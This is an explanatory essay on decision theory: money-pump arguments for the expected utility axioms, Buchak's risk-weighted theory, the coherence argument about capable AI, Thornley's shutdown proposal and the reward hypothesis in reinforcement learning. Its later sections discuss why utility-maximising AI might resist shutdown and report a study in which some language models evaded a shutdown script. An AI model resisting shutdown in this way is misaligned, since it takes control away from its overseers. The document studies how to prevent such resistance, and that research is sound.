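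These replies are reasonable if the question is whether each of the resolute man's choices is rational when he makes it, but they don't show that he loses anything. He gets the result he ranked highest at the start, and he keeps the $10. People do carry out plans they are tempted to abandon, and an agent who can do this can violate independence without losing anything, while one who can't rely on his resolve has to buy the promise.

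Allais's original choices need a separate money pump, because they don't show how someone ranks a certain million against a ten-in-eleven chance of 5 million. Gustafsson's pump uses a coin toss. Suppose a woman with Allais's preferences holds a ticket that becomes an 11 per cent chance of 1 million francs on heads. On tails it becomes the gamble from Allais's first choice, which has a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, an 89 per cent chance of 1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. After the toss, she can pay a dealer 2,000 francs to swap what she holds for a 10 per cent chance of 5 million if the coin landed heads, or for a certain million if it landed tails.

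She will accept either swap. But before the toss, her ticket gives her a 5 per cent chance of 5 million and a 50 per cent chance of 1 million, and the swaps don't change those chances. She can foresee paying 2,000 francs for nothing. If the dealer asks for 1,000 francs not to offer a swap, she will pay him, although she could have kept the ticket for free by refusing to swap.

### Why continuity is different

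Suppose a woman would turn down £100 if it came with any risk of death, and she holds a £100 prize that carries a one-in-a-billion risk. She would rather be safe with nothing than keep the prize, and she would rather have £1 than nothing, so she will give up £99 to have the risk removed. She would pay the same if the risk were one in a trillion.

A dealer can collect £99 from her almost every time without changing what happens to her. Very occasionally, though, the payment saves her life, which she values above any sum of money, so she isn't paying for something she already had. Gustafsson admits that this is only "almost" a money pump. His conclusion depends on assuming that it is irrational to pay a fixed amount for a change that is arbitrarily unlikely to make a difference, and he grants that this may be less plausible than the assumption behind the other pumps.

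The same assumption rules out someone who would pay a fixed sum for any chance, however tiny, of an infinitely good prize. That looks more like fanaticism, but we should expect an agent who values one outcome infinitely more than another to pay for tiny probabilities of getting it. Gustafsson finds his argument compelling only when such infinite differences in value are not rationally allowed.

No sequence of offers can guarantee a loss for an agent who violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms. One such agent ranks options by her chance of survival and uses money to break ties. Because she satisfies the other axioms, her preferences at each later step agree with the plan she ranked highest at the start, so a dealer has no change of mind to exploit. Gustafsson cites a similar example by Kowalczyk, in which the agent looks at the worst possible outcomes first, and accepts that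 no pump can make such an agent suffer a sure loss.

### Giving the worst case more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks a rational person may violate independence. Her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* presents a theory of how ideally rational people choose, rather than people who are confused or limited, as Briggs (2015) explains in a review. Besides utilities and probabilities, the theory includes how much a person cares about improving the chance of a good result compared with guaranteeing a tolerable one. Someone who faces a gamble once will get one of its outcomes, not their average, so Buchak lets each person decide how much weight the worst outcomes deserve.

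Her formula has the same form as rank-dependent utility. Suppose a cautious woman weights each increase in utility by the square of her chance of getting at least that much. If nothing has a utility of 0, 1 million a utility of 1 and 5 million a utility of 2, Allais's first gamble is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901 to her, so she takes the certain million, worth 1. In the second choice, the 11 per cent chance of 1 million is worth 0.0121 and the 10 per cent chance of 5 million is worth 0.02, so she takes the chance of 5 million. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would make the same second choice but would take the gamble over the certain million in the first.

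Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, notes that Buchak accepts maximising expected utility as one rational way to choose, but denies that it is the only one.

According to Briggs's review, most of the objections Buchak answers in the book are charges that risk-averse people are inconsistent. The money pumps for independence are an example. Buchak can't answer the coin-toss version by rejecting its assumptions about chances, since she agrees that the same chances with less money are worse. She can instead reply that the woman never really had the option of keeping the ticket for free, because the woman can't make her later self refuse the swap. Paying 1,000 francs is then the best the woman can do. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is sensible given her preferences, but he blames those preferences for putting her in that position.

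*Buchak on risk and rationality III*, a 2014 blog post, recalls an earlier worry that doesn't depend on money pumps. The worry is that anyone who departs from expected utility has preferences that don't match her own estimates of what her options are worth. Allais's first gamble, for example, has an expected utility of 1.09. If that is the cautious woman's best estimate of its value, she takes the certain million even though she estimates that it is worth less than the gamble. Someone who shares Buchak's view can reply that the estimate isn't all that matters. The gamble's true value will turn out to be 0, 1 or 2, and it seems reasonable to care about how far below the estimate it might fall.

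Another difficulty is that people face many gambles over a lifetime. Suppose the cautious woman is offered a bet with an even chance of gaining 3 units of utility or losing 1. She squares her chance of winning, so she values the bet at −1 + 0.25 × 4 = 0 and has no reason to take it. Now suppose she is offered a hundred such bets, with independent results and utilities that add up. Together they have an average payoff of 100 units, and good and bad luck largely cancel out, so her formula values the package at about 89.

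If she considers all the bets together, she chooses much as an expected utility maximiser would, which leaves less for Buchak's theory to explain. If she considers them one at a time, she may turn them all down and miss a combination she values highly. Buchak's theory therefore matters most for rare and very large risks that other gambles can't balance out, such as Allais's choices between gambles worth millions.

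### What the pumps assume

Gustafsson's central assumption is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what you could have kept for free. Few people would dispute this, but the money-pump arguments also depend on other assumptions.

| Assumption | Axioms | Critics and alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Only the options still open matter to a choice | Completeness, transitivity, independence | McClennen and Machina reject it, and Petersen's rule looks back at earlier options |
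| An agent predicts her later choices and works backwards | Completeness, transitivity, independence | Ahmed proposes self-regulation instead |
| Preferences are irrational if they would force an irrational choice in any possible situation | All four | Richard Pettigrew objects that the agent may never expect to meet a pump |
| Two outcomes count as different only if it is rational not to be indifferent between them | All four | Schick and Paul Anand would describe outcomes more finely |
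| If a series of choices is irrational, so is at least one choice in it, given rational beliefs and preferences | Completeness | Rabinowicz offers a counterexample |

The arguments also build on one another. Gustafsson's pump for completeness doesn't assume the other axioms, but his argument for full transitivity assumes completeness, his argument for the version of independence used in the theorem assumes both, and his argument for continuity assumes all three. If the donor may keep the gap in her preferences, the later arguments lose a premise. Some of them still work in a weaker form. The car buyer's strict cycle and the pair of preferences about the $3,000 each lead to a loss whether or not the agent can compare other options.

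Another common objection is that money-pump arguments would count even rational preferences as irrational. Suppose a dealer offers a man £1, then another £1, and so on for ever, but if the man never stops, he must return everything and pay a penalty. He prefers more money to less, which is surely rational, so it seems he should accept every offer and end up with a loss. Gustafsson answers that if the man could foresee accepting every later offer, he would refuse the first one, so he can't be rationally required to accept them all. This blocks the objection but doesn't settle when the man should stop, and Gustafsson only sketches an answer to that.

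The case against cyclic preferences is the strongest of the four. A resolute car buyer could avoid paying by refusing every offer, but she has no favourite plan, because for each car she might end up with, there is another she would rather have. The resolute man in the two-stage draw does have a clear favourite among his plans and only has to carry it out.

An agent who violates independence can lose money if he can't commit to a plan and expects to choose at each step by his preferences at the time. The donor, whose preferences are incomplete, can avoid a loss just by breaking ties in a way that respects what she has already turned down, which is easier than acting against a preference. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and deny that rational agents, human or artificial, have to maximise expected utility at all. Money pumps don't refute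 this view, since an agent can have gaps in her preferences, or rank safety above any amount of money, without ever paying for something she could have kept.

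## Will capable AI systems come to maximise expected utility?

An agent that pays for what it could have kept for free is wasting money, and companies that build AI systems have good reason to remove waste. Some AI safety researchers have inferred that capable AI systems will come to maximise expected utility. According to Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro first sketched this reasoning in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety research, developed it from 2015. Researchers call it the coherence argument:

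1. An agent whose choices don't fit any utility function will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, which is a plan that is worse than another available plan by the agent's own preferences.
2. Sufficiently capable AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, the choices of sufficiently capable AI systems will fit some utility function.

Researchers think an expected utility maximiser would probably try to stay switched on and gather resources, because both help with a wide range of goals. A powerful system that consistently pursued one of those goals might therefore resist its developers' attempts to switch it off or change it. Maximising expected utility here describes only behaviour, so an AI system could do it without storing a utility function anywhere.

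### What the theorems prove

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that no theorem establishes the first premise, although people who use the argument often write as if several did. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that satisfying the four axioms is equivalent to maximising expected utility, but dominated strategies don't appear in it or in Savage's theorem.

Dutch book arguments also involve losses, but they show only that an agent's probabilities are inconsistent and put no limits on what it may prefer. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's stated probabilities, that together guarantee it a loss. Suppose a man thinks rain tomorrow is 60 per cent likely and a dry day is also 60 per cent likely. He would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't, so he would spend £1.20 to get £1.

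The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closer. Roughly, the theorem is that if no other policy dominates an agent's policy, then the agent is maximising expected utility for some set of probabilities. But it assumes that the agent's preferences over the possible results are complete and transitive. Those are two axioms the coherence argument is supposed to establish, so relying on the theorem to establish them would be circular.

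That leaves money-pump arguments, which depend on assumptions about how an agent plans. The donor who cannot rank reading lessons against longer lives avoids every loss by never choosing anything worse than an option she has turned down. Thornley argues that an AI system could follow the same rule. Its preferences would then be incomplete, so no utility function could represent them, but it would never follow a dominated strategy.

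One reply is that this is partly a dispute about words, because the argument has only left out a condition, as plain-English summaries of theorems usually do. If an agent already has complete preferences, a strict cycle does expose it to a sure loss, and the complete class theorem supports much of the rest of the argument. But completeness is a substantial condition, because an agent that has to choose between two options may still have no preference between them.

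Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works as a prediction about AI systems. He still rejects the premise because nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. He imagines an AI system that treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, so it would pay a fixed sum to remove any chance of it, however small. A swindler might offer to prevent infinite suffering for £100. But the system would have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere, so its violation of continuity needn't make it easy to cheat.

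### A reason to fill the gaps

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) give a different reason to expect complete preferences. Wentworth once argued that an agent could keep its preferential gaps without harm, but he and Lorell now argue that such an agent would do better, by its own preferences, if it committed in advance to filling them.

Their example is two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and act as a single agent. They give the toppings these utilities:

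| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David agree to swap their pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

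Both friends can gain by giving up a veto. Suppose they get one offer each evening, including 10 chances in a typical year to swap mushroom for anchovy and 20 to swap anchovy for pepperoni. John promises to allow every swap from mushroom to anchovy. David tosses a coin and promises to allow every swap from anchovy to pepperoni if it lands heads. On average, they gain 10 evenings of anchovy and lose 10, so they eat it as often as before. But they have pepperoni on 10 more evenings and mushroom on 10 fewer, which both prefer.

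Whichever way the coin lands, a utility function now fits the pair's choices. On heads, they rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. On tails, they still have a preferential gap between pepperoni and anchovy, but they rank both above mushroom, so they behave like someone who gives pepperoni and anchovy the same utility.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen rejects this conclusion and argues that gaps in an agent's preferences don't lead it to follow dominated strategies. John and David get stuck because they refuse every swap that isn't a clear improvement. An agent willing to choose either option when it has a gap between them could swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. If it knew that both offers were coming, Petersen's rule would stop it from keeping the mushroom pizza, because a plan that ends with pepperoni is better.

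Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge other limits. If the friends disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no deal attractive to both. The friends also look ahead when they make the deal but not when they consider a swap. This is odd in a person but less odd in an AI system, because a developer or a training process could adjust the system's preferences beforehand. Their argument is therefore a good reason to expect developers to remove gaps from systems that handle them badly, but it doesn't show that every system with gaps would benefit.

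### A robot that only twitches

Even if capable AI systems were certain to maximise expected utility, we might learn nothing about what they would do. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function, provided that the function can apply to whole histories of the world. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains the point with a creature that lies on the ground and twitches. If we make it a robot, its utility function could be:

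*U(history) = 1 if, at every moment, the robot moves exactly as it is built to move after everything that has happened so far; otherwise U(history) = 0*

Every twitch the robot makes maximises this function. The robot satisfies all four axioms, and nobody can money-pump it because its preferences concern only making the right twitch at the right time. It also has no use for money or power.

The same trick can justify behaviour that looks like a money pump. In Grace's example, a traveller pays to fly to Paris and later pays to fly home. The traveller ends up where she started with less money, but she wanted the trip.

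We therefore can't predict anything from the claim that a system maximises expected utility until we say which utility functions it might have. If we know that a warehouse robot cares only about how many boxes are on the shelves at six o'clock, and we know something about its beliefs, we can predict that it won't spend the day twitching, or carry a box out and back again. The beliefs matter because a robot that thought twitching moved boxes onto the shelves would twitch all day.

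Bales suggests that we could get this knowledge by studying how developers train current systems, or by arguing that successful systems tend to have simple goals. The scope of the goal matters too. A system that gets one unit of utility for every game of chess it wins, with no limit on when, where or how many, has a reason to keep running and acquire more computers, while one whose goal is to win a single game this afternoon has much less. Bales sees some merit in the suggestion that the expected utility model may add little once we know this much about a system's goals.

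### Pressure towards coherence

Grace accepts that any behaviour could maximise some utility function, but she doesn't think this makes the coherence argument useless. An agent's behaviour may be consistent with preferences that it doesn't have. If its actual preferences conflict, it has a reason to change, even if a different, coherent set of preferences could explain its behaviour.

In her example, an assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for something no better than she had for $5. If the assistant wants its owner to have a good membership and to save money, but weighs these two aims differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards, even though an observer could say that it just likes accepting offers.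 Fixing the problem would change what the assistant does.

An inconsistent system could revise its own preferences, its developers could correct them, or less wasteful competitors could drive it out of use. Grace expects a corrected system to resemble the original. A system that treats a red ball as worth anything from 10 to 15 blue balls will probably settle on a figure like 12, and is unlikely to come to prefer one particular sequence of trades. It will then waste fewer balls and pursue its goals more effectively. She compares the inconsistent system to a company that keeps replacing its chief executive with someone who has different plans.

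Training may push in the same direction. If developers reward a system for results, such as code that passes a test, cycling through the same states brings no reward, so training is unlikely to produce anything like the twitching robot. This is a good reply to Shah's example, but it depends on how developers train AI systems, which can't be derived from the axioms.

The strength of the pressure on agents to become consistent is unknown. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021), Grace lists four conditions that must hold for it to change an agent without outside help: the agent can notice the inconsistency, the likely losses are big enough to deserve attention, the agent sees those losses as a reason to become consistent, and it can alter its own preferences. She concedes that the pressure may often be too weak to matter. People still make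 Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution.

Bales shows that an AI system with cyclic preferences may also have a reason not to give its successor consistent ones. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To make its successor's preferences transitive, it has to remove or reverse one of these preferences. If it reverses the last one, the successor will pay to get A instead of C. But the original system prefers C to A, so from its point of view the successor would be paying to make things worse.

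### Is full consistency worth the cost?

Bales expects capable AI systems to remain exploitable in some respects, because removing every inconsistency is probably not worth the effort. An inconsistency usually does little damage unless somebody knows about it, wants to exploit it and is able to. If a system had cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, for example, a dealer would need a supply of the mineral to profit from them.

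A dealer who wants to take advantage of an AI system also has easier methods than exploiting its violations of the axioms. People usually lose money to fraud, threats or someone who knows the market better, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against any of these.

Some successful organisations tolerate inconsistency. Company boards decide by majority vote, even though this can produce cyclic preferences. Since boards do this despite strong competition, Bales infers that the cycles do little harm or that voting has benefits that make up for them. Tan and colleagues also cite work by Laibson and Yariv (2007) on how competitive markets protect people whose preferences don't fit expected utility.

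Bales's suggestion that intelligence itself might make agents less consistent is weaker. He cites a claim that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do, but rats, monkeys and jays also violate them, which makes that comparison doubtful. He argues more persuasively that an intelligent agent can distinguish more situations and have more detailed preferences about them, so it has more opportunities to contradict itself.

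Removing inconsistencies also takes effort that developers could put into something else. They might protect a trading system from losses more effectively by improving its understanding of finance than by looking for cycles in its preferences.

The limits of computation are harder to avoid. Suppose a system has to decide which of 60 projects should go ahead. It can judge each project on its own if they don't affect one another, but if the value of each depends on which others go ahead, there are about a billion billion combinations to compare. A computer that checked a billion a second would need more than 36 years. Cleverer methods often help, but nobody knows one that is fast in every case.

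Tan and colleagues draw on a 2022 result by Camara, who showed that an agent can quickly compute choices that satisfy the axioms for some simple utility functions, but not for a large class of others. For those others, the agent could approximate the best choice and sometimes break the axioms, or it could satisfy the axioms but give up even on getting close to the best choice. In the example, it could satisfy the axioms by pretending that the projects don't affect one another, but it might then pick a much worse set of projects. An agent that cares about results may therefore do better if it accepts some violations of the axioms.

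Expected utility can still be a useful model of AI systems. Bales thinks competition and training will push them closer to maximising it than they would otherwise be, especially in situations they meet often or where people could easily exploit them. This weaker conclusion is consistent with Grace's argument, but it means a capable system could still be far from maximising expected utility.

### Leaving gaps on purpose

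If capable AI systems don't have to maximise expected utility, developers could deliberately build systems that violate an axiom. Tan and colleagues suggest leaving some of a system's preferences incomplete, partly because people often have no settled preference themselves. For example, a student may be unable to compare a career in medicine with one in music. An assistant that ranked every career might steer her towards one before she had made up her mind.

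Their other reason is safety, where they build on a proposal by Thornley. He wants an AI system that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out a theorem Thornley used to show why this is difficult.

Suppose a warehouse robot's shutdown button has a 30 per cent chance of being pressed at noon. The robot can cut the chance to 10 per cent by blocking the button, or raise it to 90 per cent by trying to press the button itself. If it prefers the outcome of continuing to work, it will block the button, because that makes this outcome more likely. If it prefers the outcome of shutting down, it will try to press the button.

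The theorem assumes that the robot's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. It also assumes that the robot prefers a higher chance of a better result, and is indifferent when one part of a lottery is replaced by another that it likes equally. The last two assumptions are that the robot plans by working backwards from its later choices, and that it doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

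A robot with complete preferences could still leave the shutdown button alone if it were exactly indifferent between shutting down and carrying on, but the chance to move one extra box would end that indifference. If it instead had a preferential gap between the two options, it might still prefer neither after such a small improvement.

Thornley therefore proposes that an AI system should have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything the system does and that happens until it shuts down. The robot would prefer moving 100 boxes before shutting down at six o'clock to moving 99 in the same time, but would have no preference between either of these and moving 40 boxes before shutting down at noon.

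Suppose that blocking the button takes the robot as long as moving one box:

| Choice | Shutdown at noon | Shutdown at six |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 40 boxes (30% chance) | 100 boxes (70% chance) |
| Block the button | 39 boxes (10% chance) | 99 boxes (90% chance) |

A robot that maximised the expected number of boxes would block the button, because blocking it raises the average from 82 to 93. Thornley's robot compares only outcomes with the same shutdown time, so it compares 40 boxes with 39 and 100 with 99. In both cases it gets one more box by leaving the button alone, so it has no reason to give up boxes to delay shutdown or to bring it forward.

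The gap guarantees this behaviour only if the robot also has a rule against choosing an option that is worse for some shutdown times and better for none. In 2025 Thornley argued that, under some further conditions, a system with these gaps would maximise expected utility while ignoring how its actions change its chances of running for each length of time. The proposal also requires that the robot lose something by resisting shutdown. If it could block the button without losing anything, its preferences would allow it to do so.

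Tan and colleagues extend the idea to an assistant that handles many kinds of task. If the assistant adds up its success across all its tasks, it has an incentive to persuade its user to set easy ones. They propose giving it complete preferences only between trajectories with the same tasks at the same times. It would then try to do each task well without trying to influence which tasks it received. They accept that nobody yet knows how to give a large AI system incomplete preferences of this kind.

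### Can training produce these gaps?

Thornley and colleagues have designed a training method for this purpose. It rewards an agent for how much it collects compared with the most it could have collected in a run of that length, so the agent gains nothing by lasting longer. The reward also shrinks if the agent keeps choosing the same length. The agent therefore has to perform competently at every length and vary the length between runs to do well.

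They tested the method in gridworlds, small simulated mazes where an agent collects coins and can press a button to delay its shutdown. The agents learned to collect coins efficiently and to choose between shorter and longer runs more or less at random. Cullen and colleagues later reported that neural-network agents and a language model continued to behave this way in situations they hadn't met in training.

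These results show that a system can be competent without consistently trying to last longer. They are weaker evidence that it has a preferential gap, because an indifferent agent might also choose at random. The choices were much simpler than those faced by a system that understands why its developers might want to shut it down.

If Wentworth and Lorell are right, a system with gaps would have a reason to fill them, and might end up favouring longer runs as a result. They conclude that the shutdown proposal fails unless someone finds a way around their argument. Petersen's rule may be one, because the pressure towards coherence comes from losses, and a system that loses nothing through its gaps has no obvious reason to fill them. But developers would have to train the system both to have the gaps and to follow the rule.

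### Do AI systems need such gaps?

The case for building gaps into AI systems is stronger if they would otherwise resist shutdown. In a 2026 study that Thorstad discusses, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

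Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the resistance rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction cut its rate to 2 per cent. In 2025 Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had already found that three leading models stopped resisting once told exactly how to allow the shutdown.

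Thorstad points out that no catastrophe was at stake in this task, and that most of the thirteen models showed little sign of resisting. Those that did resist may have been giving priority to their assigned task. Their behaviour shows that unclear instructions can lead to resistance, but it doesn't show that they were maximising expected utility or that they valued staying switched on.

He also questions how much the theorem proves about catastrophic risks. The theorem concerns a system that prefers to keep working, but staying switched on might conflict with something else the system values, such as respect for human wishes. He gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something unpleasant he has picked up on a walk but drops it when asked. An AI system might similarly prefer to keep working unless someone asks it to stop. Some responses of this kind reject the assumption that a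 system doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button.

Thorstad's main objection to technical solutions such as Thornley's is that they impose a high "safety tax", meaning that the system performs worse. For example, if a flat battery counted as a shutdown, the warehouse robot would have no reason to spend time recharging, because it ignores how long it will keep running. If only the button counted, its developers would have to train it to avoid a flat battery but not a button press.

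## When can an AI agent's goal be written as a reward?

Thornley and colleagues trained their coin-collecting agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a number called its reward. Developers who use this method have to express whatever they want from the system as a reward. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is true of a goal exactly when the goal satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and one further condition about time.

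### States, policies and rewards

Imagine a robot that patrols a warehouse. At each step it is in some state, such as "at the east door with a low battery", and takes an action, such as going to the charger. The state and the action fix the probabilities of the next state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. After each step the robot receives a reward, and its return is the discounted total:

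*r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …*

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 after one step and 8.1 after two. The value of a policy is its expected return. Developers normally use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

In one sense the hypothesis is trivially true. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, note that a designer who wants one particular policy can give a reward of +1 whenever the robot takes the action that policy would take and −1 otherwise. But she must already know the right action in every state. Training also rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies correctly too. For this reason Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, count a reward as expressing a goal only if it ranks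 all policies in the same order as the goal does.

### A condition on time

Bowling and colleagues treat histories as the outcomes. A history is everything the agent observes and does, from its first step to its last, and a policy in a given environment produces a lottery over histories. If someone's preferences among these lotteries satisfy the four axioms, every history has a utility. The designer then has a reward of a kind, the change in utility at each step, but calculating it may require the whole history up to that step.

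The extra condition, temporal γ-indifference, makes the latest step enough. Take two lotteries over histories, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The step may shrink the difference between them by a factor γ(t), but it must not reverse their order, and the factor must be the same for every A and B:

*u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]*

The condition can also be stated without utilities. Suppose t is an hour of charging, A is a good shift, B is a bad shift and γ(t) is 1. One coin toss gives "charge, then good shift" on heads and "bad shift" on tails. Another gives "charge, then bad shift" on heads and "good shift" on tails. The condition requires the owner to be indifferent between the two tosses. Both give an even chance of either shift and an even chance of charging, so she must not care which shift the charging delays. If γ(t) is one half, the condition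 applies to tosses of a coin that lands heads two-thirds of the time.

The reward now follows in a few lines. Let B be the empty history, in which nothing happens, and give it a utility of 0. The equation becomes u(t, then A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A). If we call u(t) the reward for step t and apply the equation to each step in turn, a history of three steps has this utility:

*r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃)*

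This is a discounted total of rewards, each of which depends on a single step. Conversely, any such reward satisfies all five conditions. The preferences also determine the discount, so the engineer can't choose it for convenience. A discount factor of 1 at every step gives a plain sum, and a factor of 0 marks a step after which nothing matters, such as the end of a game.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached nearly the same result from a condition that is easier to check, which they call memorylessness. It requires that putting the same past in front of two lotteries never changes which one the agent prefers. The utilities of futures with step t in front then describe the same preferences as the utilities without it, so one set must be a positive affine transformation of the other. This again gives each step a reward and a multiplier for everything after it.

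*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) had earlier used a longer argument, with three new axioms and an assumption that the past doesn't matter. The three results differ mainly in which multipliers they allow.

| Work | What the agent ranks | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Pitis | Starting states, each with a plan | Any number above 0, if the distant future still fades |
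| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Histories | Any number above 0 |
| Bowling and colleagues | Histories | From 0 to 1 |

A multiplier above 1 makes everything after a step count for more. If the agent could repeat that step forever, its utility might grow without limit, so earlier theorists ruled out such multipliers. Pitis replies that some steps can't be repeated, just as a chess player can't repeat an opening pawn move in the same game.

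All three results let the discount vary from step to step, while most developers fix it. Pitis shows what a fixed discount leaves out with the example of a walker on a cliff with three parallel paths, who can jump down a level but never climb back. Walking forever on the high path has a utility of 50, on the middle path 0 and on the low path 100. Going down from the middle path is worth 80 if she does it now and 70 if she waits a step. Going all the way down from the high path is worth 70 if she starts now and 60 if she waits a step. With a fixed discount γ, these figures imply a utility of 80 − 10/(1 − γ) for staying on the middle path forever and 70 − 10/(1 − γ) for staying on the high one. The high path is then 10 worse than the middle path for any γ, although she prefers it by 50. A discount of 0.875 on the middle path and 0.5 on the high path would fit every figure.

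Pitis also proves that there is always a reward with a fixed discount that gives the best policy its correct utility. The errors affect only the other policies, but a robot is likely to end up with one of those.

### Two doors and two lights

Some simple goals can't be written as a Markov reward, even if the discount can vary. Suppose the robot alternates between an east door and a west door regardless of its actions, and shows drivers a red or green light at each. The owner doesn't mind which colour it shows, as long as it's the same at both doors.

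Let n(east) and n(west) be the number of visits to each door, with later visits discounted. These numbers are the same for every policy, because the lights don't affect where the robot goes. The value of showing red in the east and green in the west is:

*V(red, green) = n(east) × r(east, red) + n(west) × r(west, green)*

Now add up the values of the two matching policies, and then those of the two mixed ones. Each total contains every reward exactly once, multiplied by the number of visits to its door, so:

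*V(red, red) + V(green, green) = V(red, green) + V(green, red)*

If both matching policies were better than both mixed ones, the left side would be larger than the right, so no reward for single states and actions can express the owner's goal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example in which the goal is to take opposite actions. Swapping the colours at one door turns one problem into the other.

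The owner is rational by von Neumann and Morgenstern's standards, because she could give every history with matching lights a utility of 1 and every other history 0, and maximise the expected value. But she violates the time condition, because red is better than green at the west door if the light at the east door was red, and worse if it was green.

"Always move in the same direction" is another goal that no Markov reward can express on a grid. Abel and colleagues also generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions. In almost every setting they tried, at least some of the sets had no reward that made exactly the acceptable policies optimal. The proportion of sets that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient method that either produces a suitable reward or shows that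 none exists.

### Adding memory

The robot's owner can solve her problem by including the last light in the state. A state is then, for example, "at the west door, having just shown red", and she can set the reward to 1 whenever the new light matches the last one and 0 otherwise. A robot that always shows the same color gets a reward of 1 at every door after the first, while a robot that alternates gets 0.

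Pitis gives a general version of this repair. Two histories that end in the same place count as the same state if they lead to the same ranking of all future plans. Preferences over the new states can't depend on the past, because any part of the past that matters is already in the state. But there may be infinitely many new states even when the original environment had only a few.

At the extreme, the state is the whole history. A reward then exists for every goal that satisfies the four axioms, but it is no more informative than a utility function over whole histories. The reward would also be hard to learn from, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length and the robot would almost never see the same one twice.

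The designer can hold the memory instead of the robot. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to a designer who observes more than the agent and bases its rewards on those observations. An owner with a camera on both doors could reward matching lights even if the robot had no record of the last light, though the robot might then find it harder to learn what she was rewarding.

### Caution about risk

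A developer may want a system that avoids large gambles with its return. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that has an even chance of earning 11 or nothing. The gamble earns 5.5 on average, so a system that maximises expected return takes it. The usual way to model caution is a concave utility function, such as the square root of the total return. With nothing earned so far, the certain 5 has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.66, so a cautious system chooses the certain 5.

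If the robot has already earned 100, the square root of 105 is 10.25 and the gamble is worth 10.27, so it should now gamble. The robot satisfies all four axioms because it maximises expected utility, but it violates the time condition because its earlier earnings reversed its ranking of the same two options. Adding the running total to the state would fix this.

Skalse and Abate prove that, without that repair, the problem is very general. If the discount is constant and at least 0.5, two rewards that rank all conceivable histories the same way must give returns that differ only in unit and zero point. So the return from one can't be the square root or logarithm of the return from the other. In a particular environment, many of those histories are impossible, so a suitable reward may exist. But the designer would need to know the environment in detail to find it, and it might fail in any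 other environment.

The requirement of a constant discount matters because the time condition can also hold with a discount that varies. Suppose the robot adds up its earnings without discounting and has the utility function 1 − exp(−αx), where x is the total and α is positive. Earning c at the start multiplies every later difference in utility by exp(−αc), whatever the later options are, so the time condition holds with a discount that depends on how much the robot earns at each step.

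Another way to discourage risk is to subtract a penalty for variance from the average return. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses another 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the problem to the time condition and suggest adding memory to the state.

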